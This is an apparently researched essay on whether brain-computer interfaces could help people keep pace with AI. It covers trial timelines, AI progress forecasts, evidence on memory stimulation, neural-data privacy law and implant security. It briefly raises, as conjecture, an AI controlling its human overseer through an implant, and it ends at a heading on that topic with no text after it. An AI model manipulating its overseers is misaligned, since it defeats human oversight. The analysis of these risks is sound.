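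On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the FDA had approved LINK, the first US pivotal trial of an implanted BCI. A pivotal trial is meant to produce the evidence of safety and effectiveness that regulators use to decide whether a company can sell a device. More than 30 people had received Neuralink implants by then. LINK is for people with severe paralysis from ALS, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Neuralink Wins FDA Approval for First US Pivotal Brain-Implant Trial* that enrolment has opened. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the announcement did not include the number of participants or the length of the trial.

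*Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial*, from the news site AiSeek (2026), says participants will be followed for 24 months after surgery. If that is right and LINK takes until the end of 2027 to fill its places, the last participant will finish at the end of 2029. The FDA might accept earlier results, but even then it would be deciding only whether people with ALS could have the implant.

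Evidence on long-term safety will take longer. Neuralink's first US trial, PRIME, checks for harm in the first year and then for up to six years, according to a copy of its registry entry on Syfrah. The study is due to end in January 2031. Faisal reports that Neuralink recently moved the date for its main results to September 2027, 15 months later than the registry listed in January 2026. The British version also lasts 12 months before long-term follow-up begins. UCLH (2025), the London hospital trust running it, asks participants for at least three one-hour research sessions a week. Healthy people with jobs might not think this worthwhile, even if paralysed volunteers do.

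Other US companies are at an earlier stage. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that Synchron had raised $200 million and was preparing a pivotal trial for the same year. The pause came five months later. Paradromics is running an early feasibility study, and in October the FDA let it recruit nationwide instead of only within a four-hour drive of a participating hospital. Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, would stimulate the visual cortex of blind people. Musk said on 3 December that the first operation was imminent (zhangguanghua, 2026, *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon*). The idea is decades old, and *Silicon Valley new focus on brain computer interface* describes early experiments in which electrodes on the visual cortex helped blind people recognise simple objects.

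China was the first country to approve an implanted BCI for sale. Its regulator cleared NEO, made by the Shanghai company Neuracle, on 13 March 2026, and a hospital performed the first commercial operation on 13 July. NEO detects a paralysed person's intention to grasp and moves a robotic glove. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that NEO had gone through a trial of 32 patients and that commercial health insurance already covers it. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that regulators have also chosen an implant from NeuroXess for a faster review. The government has included BCIs in its plan for 2026 to 2030. But *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (Liu, 2026) says that most Chinese BCI companies are still doing research, running trials or just starting to treat patients.

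NEO won approval with only eight electrodes, which rest on the protective membrane around the brain. This design suits its patients, because opening and closing a glove takes little information and leaving the brain untouched makes the surgery safer. But it shows why medical demand may not produce the hardware that a merge needs. Regulators ask whether a device helps patients enough to justify its risks, and extra channels that don't help patients make approval harder. A pivotal trial also discourages a company from changing its design, because the results apply to the device tested.

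Nobody has published a dated plan for selling implants to healthy people. Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors, says Neuralink intends to explore voluntary enhancement once it has consistently shown that its implants are safe. Musk's forecast that people without disabilities would use BCIs between 2025 and 2027 now looks almost certain to fail, at least for implants. Approval for patients could give healthy people quicker access to implants, because US doctors may use an approved device for purposes its maker cannot advertise. Regulators also allow some surgery on people who could manage without it, such as laser eye surgery for people who could wear glasses. But laser eye surgery offers a large benefit at low risk, unlike an implant that only matches a computer mouse.

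### How fast AI is moving

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January 2026 update found a doubling time of a little over four months since 2023. At that pace, task length would double about 17 times in the six years it takes the number of recorded neurons to double once.

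Such a trend probably won't continue unchanged for six years, and completing longer software tasks is not the same as having better judgment. But the gap would remain large even if one of the two rates were wrong by a factor of three. AI progress has also sped up by at least one other measure. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) calculated that errors by OpenAI's base models in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

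Forecasts of when AI will outperform people vary much more. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. It gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence was an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, a narrow basis for such a large claim.

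The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported far later dates. The institute asked its panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly nonphysical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert answered 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) answered 2047. This milestone is harder to reach in one respect, because a single occupation in which people stay ahead would delay it. The panel also answered in April and May, before much of the year's progress.

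| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| AI can replace the best human AI researchers (AI Futures Project) | Probably 2027 |
| Main results due from Neuralink's first US trial | September 2027 |
| Follow-up ends in LINK, if it fills its places by the end of 2027 | End of 2029 |
| Neuralink's first US trial ends | January 2031 |
| AI beats strong professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation (panel medians) | 2047 to 2050 |
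| Implants reach 1 million channels, doubling every six years | About 2086 |
| Implants reach 100 million channels, doubling every six years | About 2126 |

If the AI Futures Project is right, AI will overtake the best researchers before Neuralink has finished testing a device that lets people move a cursor. If the panel is right, there are 21 to 24 years left. If channel counts keep doubling every six years, implants would have 11,000 to 16,000 channels by then, still far short of a million. But two decades would be enough to get several generations of implants through trials and perhaps to offer them to some healthy volunteers. On the slower forecast, then, BCIs could help to a limited extent, but people could not merge with AI unless the hardware improves much faster than it has.

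The deadline could come before AI surpasses people at everything. Shulman's argument for enhancement depends on improving decisions made before AGI, and companies are making some of those decisions now.

### Whether AI could speed up neurotechnology

AI is already improving decoders, and a company can send better software to existing implants without another operation, so these gains could spread quickly. AI could also help design thinner electrodes, more efficient chips and the proteins that Merge Labs wants to add to neurons. If AI made hardware progress ten times as fast, the number of channels per implant would double about every seven months, reaching a million in six years and 100 million in ten.

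Animal tests and human trials are much harder to speed up. Suppose an implant for healthy people would normally take 20 years to develop: 12 years of research and design, then eight of animal tests and human trials. If AI did the research and design ten times as fast, the total would fall to 9.2 years, and if AI did them instantly, it would still be eight. More researchers, human or artificial, cannot make a wound heal sooner or show today what an electrode will do to the brain in ten years. Paradromics, for example, took four years to show that its electrodes could last that long in a sheep.

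AI might shorten the trials as well. It could predict which designs will fail, simulate how tissue will react, or find early signs of damage so that trials need not wait years for it to develop. A very capable AI might predict biology well enough to make many tests unnecessary. Regulators would still have to trust its predictions, and they would probably want to compare them with results from real patients first, especially for an operation on people who are not ill.

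But the AI that could do all this is roughly the AI people hoped to keep pace with. An AI able to compress decades of neuroscience into a few years could presumably do the same for AI research, where experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for patients to recover from surgery. AI companies would also have a strong commercial reason to use it there first. Even with a tenfold speed-up from 2027, implants would not reach a million channels until about 2033, six years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best AI researchers.

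AI could help improve implants in time if it became good at neuroscience well before it became dangerous, or if governments stopped AI development at a level that was useful but still controllable. After such a halt, researchers could spend years improving implants with existing AI. A halt would suit Yudkowsky and Soares, but it depends on a political agreement that neurotechnology does nothing to bring about.

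## Whether stimulating the brain improves thinking

Most of the implants now in human trials read movement or speech, so adding channels to them would not by itself make anyone a better thinker. To improve thinking directly, a device would have to stimulate the brain. Researchers have tried this with implanted electrodes, with currents and magnetic pulses applied to the scalp, and more recently with ultrasound. The best results are for remembering recent events, but the gains are modest and rarely extend to other kinds of thinking.

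### Pulses timed to catch a lapse

Nearly all the evidence from memory implants comes from people with epilepsy. When drugs don't control their seizures, surgeons may temporarily put electrodes in the brain to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to take memory tests while the electrodes are in place.

Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) recruited 25 such patients for *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*. Each patient saw 12 nouns one at a time, did some arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many nouns as they could. After at least three sessions, the researchers trained a separate classifier for each patient to distinguish brain activity that preceded remembering from activity that preceded forgetting. In later sessions, whenever the classifier's estimated chance of recall fell below 50%, the system passed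 half a second of current between two neighbouring electrodes. Engineers call this closed-loop stimulation because the brain activity the device records determines when it stimulates.

The classifier was only a little better than guessing. Given one word that a patient later recalled and one that they forgot, it ranked the recalled word higher 61% of the time. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, made patients 15% more likely to recall a word. Stimulating other areas did not help. These patients had recalled about 26% of the words in earlier sessions, so a 15% gain on every word would raise their recall from 3.1 words per list to 3.6. However, the system stimulated the brain for only about half the words, and the 15% gain was only just statistically significant.

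A larger analysis supports the idea. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026) examined 61 sessions with 50 patients. Closed-loop pulses raised recall by 12.4% on average, while pulses at random times made no reliable difference. But nearly all the benefit went to patients who normally recalled less than 30% of the words. They gained 21.5%, while the others gained 2.8%, which could easily be chance. Such a split can be a statistical accident, because patients who happen to do badly on the comparison lists will seem to improve on the rest. But random pulses did not produce the same split, so at least some of it is probably real. A few patients got worse even when the pulses were well timed.

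The position of the electrodes matters too. In *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, memory improved only when the current reached targets near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect brain areas. Better targeting might therefore produce larger gains than the averages above.

It is less clear that better targeting would help someone whose memory already works well. Michael Kahana, who led the research programme, told Remaly that in earlier work, pulses delivered while a patient's memory was working well tended to harm it. A device that only corrects lapses could bring people up to their own best level more often, but it wouldn't raise that level, so it is better suited to restoring memory than to augmenting it.

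### Playing back a pattern

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018) tried to copy the brain's own signals in the hippocampus, where they pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers recorded neurons in both regions while patients looked at an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. From the trials that patients got right, they built a model that uses CA3's activity to predict how CA1 should fire. In later trials, a computer calculated this pattern as the patient looked at an image and stimulated CA1 to match.

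Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) reports that eight patients did 37% better on the short-delay task and 35% better at recognising photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier. Random stimulation did not help. These are the largest gains from any implant described here, but they come from very few people.

The model did not use information about which image the patient was looking at. It strengthened memorising rather than inserting a particular memory. In a follow-up, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2024), Roeder, She and colleagues from the same group tried to make the patterns specific by deriving a separate one for each of five categories, such as animals and tools, from the recordings of each of 14 patients.

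Three patients improved overall and four got worse. When the researchers looked at each patient and category separately, memory improved significantly in nine of 67 combinations and declined in five. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of the 67 would look significant by chance. Each comparison also used so few trials that it had only about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect.

The most informative result came from deliberate mismatches, such as playing the pattern for buildings while a patient looked at a plant. The wrong pattern improved memory in seven combinations and harmed it in nine. If the patterns carried their intended content, the wrong one should rarely have helped. Roeder and colleagues accept that the patterns were less specific than they had hoped. Almost all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. None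 of the four patients with intact memory who received this stimulation improved in any category.

### Similar methods, opposite results

Mohan and Jacobs (2024), in *Why does invasive brain stimulation sometimes improve memory and sometimes impair it?*, list 12 experiments in which implanted electrodes improved memory and nine in which they impaired it. Two of these experiments stimulated white matter in and around the hippocampus at the same frequency, but one, with seven people, found that memory improved, and the other, with 49, found that it got worse. In another experiment, stimulation helped people remember which items went together but made them worse at remembering the items themselves.

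Mohan and Jacobs blame the fixed settings that most researchers have used on very different brains. They also point out that nobody knows which of the signals that accompany memorising cause it. They propose mapping each person's responses before designing stimulation to suit them. This is a sensible plan for a clinic, but offering enhancement to large numbers of people this way would be slow.

*Augmenting hippocampal–prefrontal neuronal synchrony during sleep enhances memory consolidation in humans* describes one of the more hopeful experiments. Eighteen epilepsy patients received about 90 minutes of closed-loop stimulation during one night's sleep and none during another. Mohan and Jacobs count it among the successes because recognition was more accurate the day after stimulation. Surgeons remove these patients' electrodes after locating where the seizures start, so such trials cannot show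 whether a benefit would last for months. The review *Advances in neuroprostheses* calls current memory implants "still largely exploratory".

### Weak currents through the scalp

Stimulation through the scalp doesn't require surgery, so healthy people can try it, which makes it a better test of augmentation. In transcranial direct-current stimulation (tDCS), a battery passes a current of one or two milliamps between electrodes on the head. The current is too weak to make neurons fire by itself, but it may make them more likely to fire. Transcranial random-noise stimulation (tRNS) uses a current that fluctuates rapidly and unpredictably. For comparison, researchers give other participants a sham version that produces the same tingling at first and then switches off.

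*Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 trials in which healthy adults did mental exercises with either real or sham tDCS. Real stimulation improved working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds and use it) by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The gain was reliable on the tasks people had practised but not on other tests of working memory. At later follow-ups, the gain was about as large but only borderline statistically significant.

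Larger effects have not held up well. One widely noticed experiment reported that direct current over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, raised the capacity of visual working memory by a full standard deviation. That result came from 18 people. Jiang, Jones and von Bastian (2024), in *TDCS over PPC or DLPFC does not improve visual working memory capacity*, tested the claim on 48 people, after publishing their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw two, four or six triangles for a fifth of a second and then, a second later, had to turn one of them back to its original angle. The researchers estimated capacity as

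K = P × N

where *N* is the number of triangles and *P* is the probability that the person remembered the one in question. Someone who remembers half the time with six triangles has a capacity of three. Neither parietal nor frontal stimulation increased it. Small experiments often exaggerate effects in this way, because only an unusually large estimate will reach statistical significance.

Other work on currents is mostly discouraging. *No effects of the theta-frequency transcranial electrical stimulation* reports that a rhythmic current had no reliable effect on any of three working-memory tasks. *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects* combines 115 results for direct current and finds no electrode position or other setting that reliably worked better for working memory. Random noise stimulation may be more promising. *Differing effectiveness of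 transcranial random noise stimulation and transcranial direct current stimulation* reports a trial with 120 healthy adults in which the group receiving random noise did significantly better on a demanding memory task while the current was on.

### Learning arithmetic faster

Roi Cohen Kadosh's research group has used random electrical noise to help people learn mathematics, which is closer to useful thinking than remembering triangles. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 72 healthy young adults in three groups. One group received noise over the frontal cortex, one received it over the parietal cortex, and one received a sham. All practised for half an hour a day for five days, solving some problems by applying an unfamiliar rule and memorising the answers to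 others.

Frontal stimulation made people faster at applying the rule but had no reliable effect on memorising. The advantage seems to have shrunk over the week. In the researchers' statistical model, stimulation cut about 0.45 seconds from an average of 2.9 seconds on the first day, but only 0.12 from an average of 1.7 on the fifth. This change was not quite statistically significant. If it was real, stimulation helped people learn sooner but did not make them much faster in the end than practice alone.

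The benefit went mainly to people with weak connections between the frontal and parietal areas, who would otherwise have learned slowly. With stimulation, they did as well as the expected fast learners, or better. Stimulation worsened the performance of some others, whose connections strengthened during the week. The researchers found no sign that stimulation improved working memory, and they do not know how long the effect lasts. Although everyone in the trial was healthy, the effect looks more like helping slower learners catch up than raising the best performance people can reach.

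### Magnetic pulses and ultrasound

The strongest evidence for augmentation comes from transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). *Stronger memories through smarter stimulation* (Riddle, 2026) explains that a coil on the scalp produces a focused magnetic field, which activates neurons near the surface of the brain. The hippocampus is too deep to activate this way, so researchers stimulate a part of the surface that is well connected to it.

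*A meta-analysis suggests that TMS targeting the hippocampal network selectively improves episodic memory* (Badillo Goicoechea, Agres and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 studies with 1,009 participants. Episodic memory, the memory of events, improved by 0.44 standard deviations, which would take an average person to about the 67th percentile. Healthy young adults benefited about as much as people with memory disorders. The studies reported no serious side effects, and some found benefits weeks after stimulation, but none tested whether the gains last for months or years.

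The average is probably somewhat too high, because small studies with negative results seem to be missing from the published record. Badillo Goicoechea and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of publication bias, partly because the effect was still 0.38 after they removed extreme results. But removing extreme results does not add back any that went unpublished.

The same studies also provide the best test of transfer to other mental abilities. On tests of attention, working memory, language and executive functions such as planning and self-control, the average gain was 0.04 standard deviations. The plausible range ran from −0.01 to 0.09, so any general improvement was very small, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to become a better thinker. Badillo Goicoechea and colleagues regard the result as good news, because a treatment for memory should not disturb anything else.

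Ultrasound can reach deeper. In *Transcranial focused ultrasound stimulation enhances semantic memory*, Jung, Atkinson-Clement and colleagues (2026) aimed 80 seconds of pulses at an area in the temporal lobe that helps people connect meanings. Their 23 volunteers then did tasks such as deciding that "milk" goes with "cow". Accuracy rose by about 6% of its starting level. It did not rise reliably when the researchers aimed at a fluid-filled space in the brain instead, and a pattern-matching task did not improve either way. The effect was statistically large (0.74 standard deviations), mainly because people's scores changed by similar amounts. The researchers retested people only later in the same session. They also report that the target area had more grey matter afterwards, which would be remarkable after 80 seconds and needs to be replicated.

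Trials in patients are at an even earlier stage. *Short-Term Cognitive and Behavioral Changes After Low-Intensity Transcranial Ultrasound Stimulation* describes previous studies of ultrasound in four, nine and ten people with Alzheimer's disease. The results suggest that the treatment may be safe but do not establish that it works.

### Adding to working memory

Some supporters of BCIs want an implant that adds to working memory. One example, from niplav's list, is letting people hold 11 items in mind instead of 7. The implant might read what someone is thinking about, store it electronically and write it back before it fades, or it might supply extra circuits that the brain could learn to use.

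The closest evidence in people is the 37% gain that Hampson and colleagues reported on their short-delay task. Their patients had to remember one image at a time, so although stimulation made them more likely to remember it, the task could not show whether they could hold more. Writing back several different items would require a pattern specific to each, and Roeder and colleagues struggled to produce such patterns for even five broad categories.

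An experiment on rats seems more encouraging. In *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, researchers recorded patterns from the hippocampus of trained rats and played them into the same part of other rats' brains, which improved the recipients' working memory. However, experiments of this kind, like the one Bostrom discussed, usually involve only two levers, so the pattern needs to convey only one bit. A chain of reasoning would require conveying far more, and a skill would be harder still because it would also have to suit the recipient's body.

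None of these experiments increased the number of things a person can keep in mind. An increase could still be valuable, even to someone who can write things down, because people can compare ideas more easily when they hold them in mind together. It is a reasonable research goal, but so far almost no direct evidence supports it.

### The gap between a memory test and good judgment

Someone overseeing an AI might have to read a long plan in an unfamiliar field, notice that one of its assumptions is false and decide whether that matters. The experiments above mostly used short tasks with known answers. None tested whether stimulation improves judgment over hours or days of work on a new problem.

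The largest credible effect is the improvement of 0.44 standard deviations in episodic memory. It might help a reviewer notice that page 40 contradicts page 3, but a search function would do this more reliably. Even if a 15% gain in recall made someone 15% more capable at everything, which is a very generous assumption, it would delay their falling behind by about three and a half weeks, using the earlier formula and assuming AI doubled in ability every four months.

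The people who benefit from stimulation are also probably not the ones who would oversee AI. An AI company or a government would presumably choose overseers with good memories and strong reasoning, and in the trials with implants, people with better memories gained little or nothing. A method that helps most people and impairs a few might be acceptable across a large population, but it would be dangerous if one of those few had to decide whether to shut down an AI. Each overseer would need to be tested with and without stimulation, on work like their own, before anyone relied on stimulation to help them.

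## Risks to privacy, security and control of the brain

A BCI can harm its user even if it doesn't improve their thinking, because it records their brain activity and may also stimulate their brain. Companies already collect neural data under vague privacy policies, and some patients have lost their implants, or support for them, when a manufacturer ran out of money. Other risks, such as an AI controlling its overseer through an implant, are still conjecture.

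### What brain recordings reveal

Noninvasive devices reveal little about what people are thinking. Researchers have mostly tested decoders for these devices on words that people hear or type, not on private thoughts. A headband can pick up cruder states such as sleep, and a clinical EEG can show signs of epilepsy. Victory (2025) argues in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* that no current technology can read a mind. Measurements of neural activity give clues to what someone might be thinking or feeling, much as heart rate and browsing history do.

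Implants reveal more. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (*Cell*, 2025), Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues tested whether electrodes meant to decode attempted speech also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. The four participants could no longer speak intelligibly, three because of ALS and one because of a stroke.

The researchers first tested seven short words. Participants tried to say them, imagined saying them, heard them or read them silently, and software predicted each word from activity in the motor cortex. Random guesses would be right 14% of the time. For one woman, the software identified 98% of the words she tried to say and 73% of those she imagined saying. For another, it did better on words she heard (92%) than on words she tried to say (80%). Telling seven words apart is far from eavesdropping, but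 a speech implant may record traces of what is said to its user by people who have not agreed to be recorded.

Imagined words produced much the same patterns of activity as attempted ones, but weaker, so decoders trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance.

Three participants then silently said whole sentences they had seen on a screen. With a 50-word vocabulary, the system got 14% to 33% of words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, it got 26% to 54% wrong for the two people who tried it. They were cooperating with the researchers, and they preferred silent speech because it took less effort.

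Privacy depends more on whether an implant picks up words that people don't mean to share. Kunz and colleagues showed one woman three arrows, which she had to remember before moving a joystick in those directions. Activity in her speech area revealed which way each arrow had pointed, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The researchers found no such signal when she had to remember a single arrow, which she could easily do without words, or a drawing of three connected lines. The signal grew stronger when they asked her to memorise the three arrows in words. Another participant showed a weaker version of the effect.

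In another test, two people counted shapes of a particular colour in a crowded grid. A decoder that could output only numbers produced sequences that tended to rise, by about a half per word for one person and a third for the other, compared with one for perfect decoding. When researchers asked people to think about something such as a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when people were told to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish.

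Today's speech implants can reveal fragments of inner speech when people use words to count or remember, but they can't transcribe a train of thought. Kunz and colleagues caution that their four participants may not represent everyone, and that much private thought may not be in words.

They also tested two safeguards. Trying to speak changes the overall level of brain activity in a way that imagining speech does not, so they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. It ignored inner speech and still decoded attempted speech well, though they tested it only on stored recordings. For people who want to communicate by inner speech, they added a lock that opens when the user silently says a keyword. With one participant, the system correctly identified whether she had said the keyword 98.75% of the time, or all but one in 80 attempts. Given the statistical uncertainty, the true error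 rate could be as high as about 7%.

Both safeguards control what the decoder outputs. The electrodes still record the inner speech, and anyone who obtained the recordings could run a different decoder on them.

### Why better recordings capture what people hold back

Jiang compares a high-bandwidth BCI to a "side-channel probe". In computer security, a side channel leaks information accidentally, as when changes in a chip's power use reveal what it is calculating. While someone chooses a word, their brain may prepare several candidates, and a device that records the chosen word in more detail is likely to record the rejected ones too. A classifier might also detect a preference before the person has decided whether to state it.

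Under Jiang's rule, a decoded word counts as someone's own only once they authorise it. This is sensible for a communication aid, but it would not stop an employer or insurer from treating an unconfirmed signal as evidence.

The rule also conflicts with some of the reasons for using BCIs with AI. In Bashkansky's imagined 2027, the headband is useful because it acts on annoyance that she has not put into words. A keyword lock would block this kind of signal unless she left it open all day. The proposal to train AI on raters' unspoken doubt or distaste conflicts with the rule in the same way. A device could reduce the risk by processing signals itself and deleting the recordings, but a company that wants training data has a strong reason to keep them.

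Old brain recordings may also become more revealing. Cathy Kipp, who sponsored Colorado's neural data law, asked of data collected today, "what can you read from it five years from now" (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Her concern has some support, since Yang and Duan's improved software decoded more words from existing MEG recordings. People cannot take back a recording of their brain responses the way they can change a stolen password.

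### What companies do with the data

*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) examines the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. It is a report for the Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs and which campaigns for legal protection of the brain. The table gives some of the report's counts.

| What the documents indicate | Companies out of 30 |
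|---|---|
| The company appears to have access to neural data without meaningful limits | 29 |
| The company may share personal information with third parties | 20 |
| Users can withdraw consent in some circumstances | 16 |
| Users can have their data deleted | 14 |
| The documents mention neural data explicitly | 13 |
| The company encrypts data | 6 |
| The company will tell customers about a security breach | 5 |
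| The company does not sell data | 4 |

Eight companies published no policy that covered their devices, so a customer could not have given informed consent before buying one. Genser and colleagues conclude that 29 of the 30 companies can share data, but that figure includes nine whose documents are unclear, along with the 20 that say they can. Twenty-four companies do not mention selling data, which leaves them free to sell it but does not show that they do. The study reviewed documents and did not trace where any recordings went.

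It also predates several popular products. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes wireless earbuds with EEG sensors that NextSense launched in February 2026 to deepen sleep, and a Meta wristband that detects the intention to move before any visible movement. The firm found no major provider that explicitly prohibits using its devices' outputs in hiring, insurance or other high-stakes decisions. Companies often warn that a focus score is not a medical diagnosis. The warning protects the company, but an insurer could still ask for the score, and a court could order the user to hand it over.

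### What the law covers

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In August 2023 its Supreme Court ruled against Emotiv, a US company that sells EEG headsets. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, had bought a headset and objected that the company kept his recordings for research. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and told Chilean authorities to examine the device. The ruling set an important precedent in principle, but it decided one customer's case and gave companies no detailed rules.

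In the United States, most of the lawmaking is at the state level. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) counted five state laws in two years, and Delaware has since added a sixth. Some cover only the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), while others also cover the peripheral nerves in the rest of the body. Victory describes the first four laws, Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) describes Vermont's consumer privacy act, and WilmerHale's *Delaware Adds New Requirements for Sensitive Data, Third-Party Contracts* (2026) describes Delaware's.

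| State | Enacted | What the law covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2024 | Central and peripheral nerves | Applies only to data used, or meant to be used, to identify someone |
| California | 2024 | Central and peripheral nerves | Extra protection applies only when a business infers characteristics about a person |
| Montana | 2025 | Central and peripheral nerves | Duties may apply only to companies that handle genetic data |
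| Connecticut | 2025 | Central nervous system | Leaves out wristbands that read nerve and muscle signals |
| Vermont | 2026 | Central nervous system | Exempts health data already under federal rules, and companies with few customers |
| Delaware | 2026 | Neural data, as one kind of sensitive data | Takes effect only in January 2027 |

These gaps could affect people who use a headband that turns thoughts into text. A company that used the headband's recordings to train a decoder would not be trying to identify anyone, so Colorado's law might not apply. California's extra protection might not apply either, because working out that someone wants a plot relabelled is not obviously an inference about their characteristics.

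California's law also excludes anything inferred from nonneural information. If an EEG cap and a camera both tracked where someone was looking, only the EEG recording would count as neural data, even though the video revealed the same thing. Victory therefore doubts that the nervous system is the right thing to regulate, and recommends that lawmakers decide which uses or outcomes they want to prevent.

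State laws also differ on consent. California lets people opt out of some uses of their data, according to Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026), while Colorado and Connecticut require companies to get consent first. Bass, Berry & Sims' *You Read My Mind* adds that Connecticut makes companies disclose whether they will use personal data to train large language models, which would directly affect proposals to align AI with brain recordings.

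Delaware goes further. A company will need consent to process neural data, and the processing must be reasonably necessary for a purpose it has disclosed. It may sell the data only if the sale is strictly necessary for something the customer asked for, and it must name the buyers and get consent. California's legislature passed a similar ban on selling sensitive data, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2026, calling it "a step too far", WilmerHale reports.

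A second Vermont law, the General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises six rights, including freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. It is one of the few laws that address both reading from the brain and writing to it. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that it has no enforcement mechanism, and it leaves its terms to be defined in a report due in January 2027.

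No US federal law specifically covers neural data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but the main health privacy law, HIPAA, does not cover a company that sells headsets directly to consumers. The proposed MIND Act (Congressional Record, 2025) would give the FTC a year and $10 million to study neural data and related data, such as eye movements and voice patterns, and recommend rules. The bill's only binding limits apply to federal agencies, and they could start as late as two years and eight months after it became law. By May 2026 the bill had not advanced, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it first.

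The European Union (EU) has no separate neural data law. Its General Data Protection Regulation covers all information about identifiable people and gives extra protection to certain kinds, such as health data. Neural data is not listed as one of those kinds. A hospital's brain recordings clearly qualify as health data, but those from a gaming headset may not. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't cover physical states such as fatigue, so an employer could argue that a headband measuring tiredness is legal. The Act also bans manipulative AI that is likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a possible means of manipulation.

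In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which the UN agency calls the first global standard in the field. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* explains that the recommendation asks governments to forbid manipulative uses of neural data, marketing to people while they sleep, and any pressure to use enhancement. The recommendation covers more of the risks of a merge than any of the laws above, but it isn't legally binding. The Council of Europe has instead drafted guidelines for applying its existing data protection treaty to neural data.

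Most of these rules rely on consent, which is weak protection when users can't tell what they are revealing. Davis Wright Tremaine discusses legal scholar Jack Balkin's alternative, which is to make companies "information fiduciaries". Like a doctor or lawyer, a company would owe its users loyalty and care, whatever its terms of service said. Lina Khan and David Pozen reply that this would conflict with what companies owe their shareholders. The conflict is real, but it is also a good argument for the duty, because users most need protection when a company profits by acting against them.

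### Headsets and implants as targets

A consumer EEG headset can leak information its wearer did not mean to reveal. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues tested whether malicious software could use volunteers' brain responses to narrow down private facts such as their month of birth or their bank. On average, the attack reduced uncertainty by about 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. A month of birth carries log₂ 12, or about 3.6, bits of uncertainty, so a reduction of that size would leave the equivalent of four to eight equally likely months instead of 12. However, this was a controlled experiment, and a criminal could learn most people's birthdays far more easily from social media.

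Implants are a more serious target because some of them can stimulate the brain. In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues found that the wireless link of a neurostimulator already on the market lacked adequate security, which could have let someone nearby read its data or interfere with its settings. Other researchers call unauthorised control of an implant "brainjacking" and warn that it could cause pain, impair movement or alter emotions. They base these warnings on the known effects of stimulation. No malicious attack on a patient's brain implant has become public.

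Most of the proposed defences are standard in computer security. The implant should encrypt its data, accept commands only from devices that can prove their identity, and reject software updates without a valid digital signature. It should also have stimulation limits that no update can change, and a way for the user to switch it off. Marin and colleagues suggested creating encryption keys from the patient's brain signals.

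Each of these measures has drawbacks. A strict lock could keep out a doctor who needs to get into the implant quickly in an emergency. Encryption uses power, which produces heat inside the skull. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for dealing with security flaws. That requirement usually doesn't apply to headbands sold for relaxation, and few of the companies that Genser and colleagues studied even mention encryption.

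### An AI that can write to its overseer's brain

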